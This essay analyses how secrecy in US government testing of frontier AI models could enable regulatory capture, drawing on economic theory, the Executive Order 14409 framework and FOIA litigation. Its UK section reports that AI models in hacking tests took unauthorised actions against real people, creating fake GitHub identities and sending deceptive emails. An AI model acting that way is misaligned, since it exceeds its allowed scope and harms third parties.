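# Secret Evaluations of Frontier AI Models and the Risk of Regulatory Capture

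## What regulatory capture is, and what can be secret in an AI evaluation

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The US and UK governments test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, mainly in hacking, biology and chemistry. The companies that build the models and the security agencies that examine them keep much of what happens in the tests secret. Some of this secrecy has an obvious reason, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help someone else break into one. But the secrecy also keeps the public from watching the regulator, which may then come to serve the companies it oversees, an outcome social scientists call regulatory capture.

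### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The worry is old. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view.

The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then runs mainly for the industry's benefit. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.) Firms can't coerce people, so they try to use the state's power to do so. Stigler wrote that they ask for cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures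 against substitute products or in favour of complementary ones, and price-fixing. Industries often prefer control over entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He thought an informed public would have voted down the oil import quotas of his day, which cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. But voters can't hold a ballot on every issue, so they leave wide discretion to representatives, whom industries try to influence.

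Stigler wanted researchers to work out the purpose of a rule from who gained by it. This is where later scholars push back. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a narrower definition: regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. On their view, anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

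1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and toward the industry
3. intent and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Even the first item is hard. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. AI has fewer such statutes, and experts disagree about the goals of regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) and heard 14 distinct goals across 17 interviews. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Most of the experts did not think that US AI policy reflected capture in early 2024, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

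Under the three-part test, a lenient decision does not prove capture. If an agency tests a new model for a week and clears it for release, as the company wanted, the company may have captured the agency. But the model may also have been harmless, or the testers may have run out of time, made a mistake, or judged that a delay would harm the public more than the risk would. Carpenter and Moss call the mere fact that industry benefits "deeply insufficient" as evidence of capture.

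Regulatory capture can be hard to identify. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that defined late fees as interest, which shielded the bank from California law, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. This looks terrible, but the law professor James Kwak, who describes the case in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), grants that the rule is still defensible, because freeing banks from fifty sets of state fee limits might make credit cheaper.

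Carpenter and Moss admit that their high bar may miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are the more common error. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without the regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the regulation or replace it entirely. Capture can create the entry barriers that Stigler had in mind, but it can also weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Both kinds are conceivable in AI. A large developer might want tests that its smaller rivals can't afford, or tests that never stop a release.

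### How influence reaches a regulator

Firms can influence an agency most obviously through money, by giving to the campaigns of legislators who can then pressure it. They can also threaten the agency itself with lawsuits or political trouble, or meet with it more often than anyone else does. While US agencies were writing new financial rules in early 2011, the head of the derivatives regulator said that probably more than 90 percent of 475 recent meetings were with large institutions or corporations.

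Capture can also happen through the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason not to annoy it. Kwak cites a count of 148 former employees of US financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

Industry can also capture an agency without offering anyone a job, if the agency depends on it for information. An agency often learns about a product from the firm that makes it, and may lack the staff to check what it hears. This channel seems especially relevant to AI, because a government tester usually needs the developer to hand over the model before release.

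Kwak's own contribution is cultural capture, in which officials come to sincerely share the industry's outlook. He describes three ways this happens. Regulators trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and find it hard to act against people they meet all the time. He recounts that in 2010, staff from the team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for a bank regulator.

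Kwak expects these pressures to matter most where an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it, and frontier AI fits that description fairly well. Interviewees mentioned status as a channel of influence on AI policy in seven of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, though agenda-setting (15) and ordinary advocacy (13) came up more often.

Cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that data on officials' social ties are hard to find. Even for cultural capture, Carpenter and Moss require that firms deliberately set out to shape officials' outlook. That seems the right standard for accusing a particular agency, but it is too demanding for designing a new one. As Kwak argues, a government that guards only against material self-interest does nothing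 about every other kind of influence.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade group, separates the test from the later analysis, in which experts work out what the scores mean for real-world risk.

One example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. Newer models exist, but this one left an unusually full public record. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, the company opened an early version to its own staff on February 24 and also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations.

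The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own hacking tests. It began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a target system and find a hidden "flag". The model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But such tasks test one skill at a time, and a real attack involves dozens of connected steps. So the institute also used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours.

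The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the scores were still rising when the model reached the institute's limit on computation, so they are a lower bound on what it can do. The Decoder reported that a later version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to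 complete.

The last step was deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic's own tests had shown it finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company decided against general release and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work. According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's published safety policy did not require this, so the decision was a judgement call that people at the company made based on the evidence.

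No regulator made that decision, so it can't be an example of capture. But a score wouldn't settle the same decision for an agency either, and an industry could influence how the agency made it. Under US Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered" because of their hacking ability.

### Six things that can be secret

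"Secret evaluation" is ambiguous because an evaluation has at least six parts that someone can hide or publish. For Mythos Preview, some of these parts are public and others are secret.

1. The rules: who submits a model, when, and what the tester does with it. Anthropic's safety policy is public. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* set out the institute's approach in 2024, with tiers that ran from automated tests lasting a few days to expert work lasting several weeks. By contrast, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced US testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the government did not disclose their details.

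2. The threshold: the level of ability at which something has to follow. Anthropic publishes one for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model crosses if it compresses two years of progress into one. No published threshold triggered its decision about hacking. The threshold under Executive Order 14409 exists but is classified.

3. The test content. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking problems, and the model solved every one on every try. The network simulations are private, although the institute describes them in outline. Secrecy has a second use here that has nothing to do with security: a model that trained on the answers would make the test worthless.

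4. The results. The UK institute published success rates and failures. Figures like these gave outsiders something to work with when they doubted Anthropic's claims, as in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which compiled the public evidence. A US government exercise went differently. The public knows that Mythos found flaws in classified government systems within hours because an official told the Associated Press, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The official did not say that the model had exploited the flaws that quickly.

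5. The decision and its reasons. Anthropic published its decision to restrict the model and the main reason for it. It was less open about a separate conclusion, that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of its research. The most direct evidence for this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, it wrote, and only external reviewers got the additional detail.

6. Who took part. Anthropic named 11 launch partners besides itself and left more than 40 other organisations with access unnamed. Nor does the system card name the outsiders who ran the hacking tests. One of its descriptions closely resembles the UK institute's simulation, but it puts the expert time at "over 10 hours" where the institute says 20, so a reader can't be certain that they are the same test.

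How hard capture is to prove depends on which layer is secret. If the rules and the threshold are secret, outsiders can't tell whether policy has shifted. They will also struggle to show that the industry did anything to shift it if they don't know who took part. Hiding the test content probably does less damage, though the public then has to trust that the test was hard enough.

### Three questions behind the disagreement

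Secrecy could make a regulator more lenient, because an official who eases a requirement out of public view has less to fear from the press, the courts or the legislature. Economists have a formal model of how a regulator and a firm might collude in these conditions. But secrecy could also make a regulator tougher. Companies may hand over more information to an agency they trust to keep it confidential, and an official can be blunter in private than in a public report that might move a share price.

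People also disagree about whether insiders with security clearances can replace public scrutiny. A government can show secret evidence to these insiders, such as members of certain legislative committees or an agency's internal inspectors, and they may see far more than a journalist would. But there are few of them, they may rely on the agency to tell them where to look, and they could also be swayed by the group identity, status and familiarity that Kwak describes.

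It remains unclear whether anyone can separate the sensitive part of an evaluation from the rest. The UK institute published scores, failures and caveats for Mythos Preview without publishing a working attack, which is some reason for optimism. A threshold may be harder to publish safely, since a developer that knows exactly what it is could aim for a result just below it. If the dangerous details can usually be separated out, a government can keep them secret and still let the public check its work. Otherwise, it has to decide how much risk of capture to accept for the sake of security.

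## Who sees the results of frontier model evaluations today

During 2026 the US government gained access to more companies' frontier models and told the public less about what it found in them. It also kept most of its testing rules secret. The UK, the EU and two US states also hold back some results, but they publish at least an outline of their rules.

### CAISI's agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not provide for any public transparency about the testing and did not cover the other frontier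 developers.

CAISI partly filled the second gap on May 5, 2026, when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's AI plan. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, wrote that the agreements support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across the government may take part. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model that has had its safeguards, the training and filters that normally block dangerous requests, reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what the model can do, not just how well it refuses. Such a version would be dangerous if it leaked, which is a decent reason to do some of the work in classified settings.

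By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's announcement gives no results from any of these evaluations. The public learned about a result only if CAISI or the developer chose to release it.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Four weeks later, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which shifted responsibility towards the security agencies. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigns the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency. NIST is only one of the offices they must consult.

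These agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Before deciding whether a model is covered, the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cyber policy) and a few other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

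They also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer could do three things:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
3. work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure

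In the text, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than a month. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day window.

Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also doesn't require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public. A standard clause at the end of the order says the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a company turned down as a trusted partner couldn't sue under the order itself. The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order sets up no comparable process for biology or chemistry.

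The Congressional Research Service reviewed the order in July and found that it does not define a covered frontier model. The review also said that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review period is too short to find the risks. It was also unclear which organisations would do the technical work of building the benchmark, or with what resources.

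### CAISI's reports and the June export controls

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, but her statement neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

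CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government, so if the report is right, the pause mainly cut off the public's access to the results. The reason may have been bureaucratic rather than related to industry. Some officials reportedly thought the order gave CAISI's existing work to a new group, and the blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, described the Commerce Department as fighting the intelligence agencies for control. It is also not clear that the best-known developers wanted a weaker CAISI, since OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen it just the week before.

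The government then showed that it could restrict a model without using the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy later sued to see the framework, and its *Complaint* (2026) describes the events. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a directive to Anthropic, and within ninety minutes the company had suspended worldwide public access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a limited set of trusted partners chosen by government agencies. The government did not publish their names or how it chose them. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

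The order's licensing clause did not prevent this because it limits only what section 3 authorises. The government relied on a separate export-control power, which it had never before used to control access to an AI model.

OpenAI went through something similar without a directive. When it previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, it wrote that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes these statements and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a sharp critic of the administration, but it concedes that the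 controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

### Who has seen the framework

On August 3 a White House official said that the government had finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many people had expected to read the framework. The official replied that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported.

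Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given the administration feedback on a draft. Governments normally consult the companies that a policy will affect, but a US agency writing a binding regulation usually has to publish a draft and let anyone comment. A voluntary framework can be issued without that process, and in this case the only known comments came from three of the companies it would cover.

The White House went through the framework with a larger group on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present agreed to the arrangement. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. A month later, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*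 (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller companies and those that build open-source models were generally left out of the conversations.

What the public knows about the contents comes from leaks. Nolan's account, which draws on unnamed sources and other news reports, goes roughly like this:

- The framework covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said that the government had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".
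- Developers submit a model when it is as close to launch as possible, and not at earlier stages of training.
- A mix of administration officials reviews it, with no single agency in charge.
- During the review the model sits in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it. This may include the developer's own staff.

If the second point is right, a developer may have been using a model internally for weeks or months before the government sees it. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally from February.

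The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported this exemption the day after the meeting. It's hard to say whom the exemption helps. Open-weight developers would avoid a month's delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. The Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most would also go unreviewed. Giving large incumbents an official stamp of approval would fit Stigler's theory quite well, but sparing their cheaper rivals from review would fit it badly. Outsiders can't tell which description is closer without seeing the framework's text.

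The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and had not been published by October 13. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK because its AI Security Institute needs developers to hand over their models.

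### The coalition letter

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to President Trump on September 9 and asked him to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy nonprofit, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories also want Congress to have full access to the framework while it considers AI legislation. They accept that the government may withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, so they are not asking for the classified benchmark or the results of every test.

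The letter's signatories warn that a framework shared only with the largest AI companies could enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models, but they don't claim that capture has already happened.

The signatories are unusually mixed. They include Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, but also Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation. Some critics worry that a secret regulator will be too soft on the large developers, while others worry that it will be too hard on everyone. Adam Thierer of R Street, for example, told Fortune that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's approach.

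### The lawsuit and the withheld records

Protect Democracy tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone may request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. On August 7 it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. On September 1 it sued all four in the federal district court in Washington. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the filings, which include a motion for a preliminary injunction to speed up the process.

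The group asked for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, the criteria for access and the legal authority for the framework. It said it was not asking for classified information, the benchmark or the threshold. It argued that the request was urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so with each delay more decisions are made under rules that the public can't read. In a proposed court order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked for a completed search by September 15 and for the records by September 30.

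The two sides came to an agreement in September instead, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of records. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies. They had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages and were withholding every page. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. With its letter the office sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the entries:

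| Records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming approved trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects information classified for national security. Exemption 3 protects information kept confidential by another law, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

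The government's claim of Exemption 1 for the framework is surprising because a White House official had described it as unclassified in August. In October, the government wrote that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". Both statements could be true if part of the document is classified or if someone classified it later. But FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part, and the government said it could not separate any part of the 60 pages.

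The government says it is withholding the messages to developers because the lists of trusted partners derive from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose partners from among their own customers and the government approves them, though the index does not describe the procedure. If so, a developer has a good deal of influence over who gets early access to a powerful model. The first message is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules.

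The draft executive order is the only record the government cited about its legal authority. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration set up under the same order in July. The index lists no record of those terms.

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these exemptions. A judge could still find some of the claims too broad and order the government to release part of the framework. The index is only the government's own account of what it withheld, but it does show that the framework is short, so the seven pages are less likely to contain detailed test procedures.

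### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration has also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. That would be a wider group than the one that saw the framework.

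The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. The members also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for AI models. They did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

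One of the vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The system would give the government more information, but no plan announced so far would share it with the public. Clayton will also run a working group with Cairncross, whose office withheld the framework. The group will work on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

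### The UK, the EU and two US states

The UK's AI Security Institute, whose results for Mythos Preview appeared with scores and caveats, has also published information that reflects badly on its own work. In the summer of 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. According to Nolan, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, and researchers still don't fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets.

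A captured or merely self-protective agency would have good reason to keep that quiet. But the institute publishes by choice. It is a research body inside a government department, not a regulator, and it depends on developers' cooperation to get models before release. A future British government could tell it to stop publishing, much as US officials reportedly told CAISI.

In the EU, developers' full reports on their frontier models are confidential. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report contains the developer's evaluation results and its reasons for thinking that the risks are acceptable. The developer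 publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards if published.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as their security concerns allow.

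Other reports under SB 53 go only to the state. Developers send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, though the office must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents each year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state runs a testing programme like CAISI's, so both depend largely on what developers report about themselves.

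The federal government may override these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court and made some federal funding conditional on states not having "onerous" ones, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Congress can override state laws, which an executive order can't do by itself. A bipartisan discussion draft in June 2026 would have temporarily blocked certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If Congress blocked the state frontier AI laws before the White House published its framework, Americans would lose disclosure rules they can read while the federal rules remained unpublished.

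The table below compares the four arrangements. New York's entries describe what its law will require from 2027.

| What can be secret | US federal government | UK | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | Outline public in the order; framework withheld | General approach public | Public | Public |
| The threshold | Classified | No legal threshold for release | Developers set risk levels and report them to the AI Office | Developers set and publish their own |
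| The test content | Benchmark classified | Mostly private, described in outline | Described in confidential reports | Up to the developer |
| The results | Shared within government, and with developers and researchers "as appropriate"; public reports reportedly paused | Published for some models | Full results go to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary | Developer publishes a summary; internal-use summaries go to California only |
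| The decision and its reasons | NSA director decides coverage; no duty to publish reasons | Developer decides on release; institute publishes some of its conclusions | Developer's reasons go to the AI Office | Developer decides and publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
| Who took part | Some developers known; trusted partners withheld | Developers named in published evaluations | Signatories public; outside evaluators may appear only in the confidential report | Developer public; role of outside evaluators disclosed |

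## The case that secrecy invites capture and favouritism

Critics of the US system worry about two abuses. Companies could sway the officials who test their models, which is regulatory capture in the usual sense. Officials could also use secret rules to reward companies they like and punish those they don't. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers this favouritism only if the industry sought it. But secrecy could make both abuses easier, and both could occur at the same agency if it went easy on one developer and hard on another.

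### How a firm can pay an agency to hide what it knows

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a working paper whose final version came out in 1991, presents a formal economic model of how a firm might corrupt its regulator. The three parties are a firm, the agency that regulates it, and Congress, which sets the policy. The firm is a monopoly, and Congress pays its costs. Only the firm knows whether it is cheap or expensive to run. A cheap firm that can pass itself off as an expensive one collects payments meant for an expensive firm and keeps the difference, which economists call a rent.

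The agency's job is to find out the firm's costs. Sometimes it gets proof, and sometimes it learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide proof by telling Congress that it found nothing. Congress can't tell whether that report is honest, so a low-cost firm has a reason to pay the agency to keep quiet.

The industry could reward a regulator without a bribe, by offering a future job or, as Laffont and Tirole suggest, just by not criticising the agency in public.

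Congress can outbid the firm for the agency's cooperation. Suppose that hiding the proof is worth $10 million to the firm, and that giving the agency $1 of benefit costs the firm $2, because favours are clumsy and legally risky. The firm can then offer the agency at most $5 million of benefit, so a $5 million bonus for reporting the proof is enough to prevent the deal. In general, the bonus must be at least Φ/(1 + λ), where Φ is the firm's rent ($10 million here) and λ is the extra cost of passing a dollar to the agency. Congress also reduces the rent by giving expensive firms weaker incentives to cut their costs, which makes it less profitable for a cheaper firm to pose as an expensive one.

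In the model's equilibrium nobody takes a bribe, but the public still pays for the precautions through the bonuses, higher prices and less cost-cutting. The risk of capture can therefore be costly even without a scandal. But the model doesn't predict that capture will happen, since a government that sees the danger can pay to prevent it.

In the AI version, the unwelcome fact would be that a model's hacking ability exceeds the classified threshold. The agency could report this or say that its tests were inconclusive. The analogy is imperfect because the US government doesn't set the prices of AI models or reimburse developers' costs, and because a developer may not want to risk its reputation by releasing a model that could cause a disaster.

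I think Laffont and Tirole's finding about who gains influence is more relevant. In their model, an interest group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress uninformed. Consumers have no influence even if they organise, because they want the information disclosed and the agency can only sell its agreement to withhold it.

The information gap that matters in the model is between the agency and whoever oversees it. If Congress read every classified result in full, this gap could be small even if the public saw nothing. But Executive Order 14409 doesn't require the agencies to report their results to Congress. Briefing one committee might not be enough, because Laffont and Tirole note that the "agency" in their model could stand for a real agency together with the members of Congress who oversee it, while the rest of the legislature remains uninformed.

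A firm's opponents could also want an agency to hide evidence. In one version of the model, environmentalists want the firm to produce less because it pollutes. They gain if the agency hides proof that the firm has high costs, because a high-cost firm produces less when Congress is unsure of its costs. Similarly, people who want slower AI development might press an agency to withhold evidence that an AI model is harmless. Laffont and Tirole find that pressure from opposite sides can make regulation even less efficient instead of cancelling out.

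### An illustrative calculation

The same logic applies to a single official deciding whether to go easy on a developer. The official gains from leniency when

kS > pL + r

where S is what the firm gains from the lenient decision, k is the share of this that reaches the official (for example, as a future job), p is the chance of detection, L is what the official loses if caught, and r is the reward for being tough.

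Suppose, using invented numbers, that leniency is worth $50 million to the firm and 1% of that, $0.5 million, reaches the official. Getting caught would cost the official $2 million, and being tough would be worth $0.1 million in better promotion prospects. If p is the probability of getting caught, the official breaks even when 0.5 = 2p + 0.1, which gives p = 0.2.

| Chance of detection (p) | Benefit of leniency (kS) | Expected cost (pL + r) | Result for a lenient official |
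|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.5m | $0.2m | Gains $0.3m |
| 0.2 | $0.5m | $0.5m | Breaks even |
| 0.4 | $0.5m | $0.9m | Loses $0.4m |

Secrecy most obviously lowers p. If the rules, results and reasons are all hidden, a journalist or a rival company can't notice that a decision doesn't fit the evidence. Secrecy probably lowers r too, because people outside the agency can't praise an official for a tough decision they never hear about. If r falls to zero, the break-even chance of detection rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

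Secrecy could raise or lower L. An official caught by an internal inspector might lose a security clearance, and a career with it, but might also avoid public disgrace. If secrecy halves L and removes r, the break-even chance of detection becomes 0.5. At p = 0.4, an official who would have lost $0.4 million by being lenient now gains $0.1 million.

Secrecy could also lower k and so help the agency stay honest, because a firm can only reward an official if it knows who helped. But developers work closely with the people who test their models, so they probably have a good idea who helped. Jobs may also work better than bribes. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models officials who can hide evidence from the government and later join the firm. An official can't enforce a secret promise of a reward, but each visible hire shows the next official that the firm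 rewards those who help it. The paper considers two remedies: a bonus for reporting evidence, which raises r, and a ban on joining the firm afterwards, which lowers k.

The real stakes may be much larger than $50 million. As of June 2026, Anthropic's latest valuation was above $900 billion (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). If S were $500 million and k stayed at 1%, the official would get $5 million, and even certain detection would not be enough to deter them. In practice k would probably fall as S rises, because a salary doesn't grow in proportion to the value of one decision. Still, relying on detection alone seems risky when the stakes are this high.

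The formula leaves out conscience, and many officials would refuse such a deal at any price. It also leaves out Kwak's cultural capture, in which an official never makes this calculation. Secrecy might make cultural capture more likely too, if officials can discuss their work only with close colleagues and the developer's staff.

### Rules that only some firms have read

A firm can benefit from secrecy without influencing any test. A developer that has read the White House framework can plan its launch around the review, prepare the secure environment that reviewers want, and decide which customers to put forward as trusted partners. A rival that hasn't read it has to guess or ask. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticised the decision to preview the framework only to selected companies for this reason. In June, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps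 in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) had made a similar objection to the classified threshold, arguing that smaller companies can't know what it is, how officials set it or how consistently they apply it.

This is a mild version of the entry barriers in Stigler's theory. New developers can still enter the market, but they face more delay and uncertainty than the companies that were involved.

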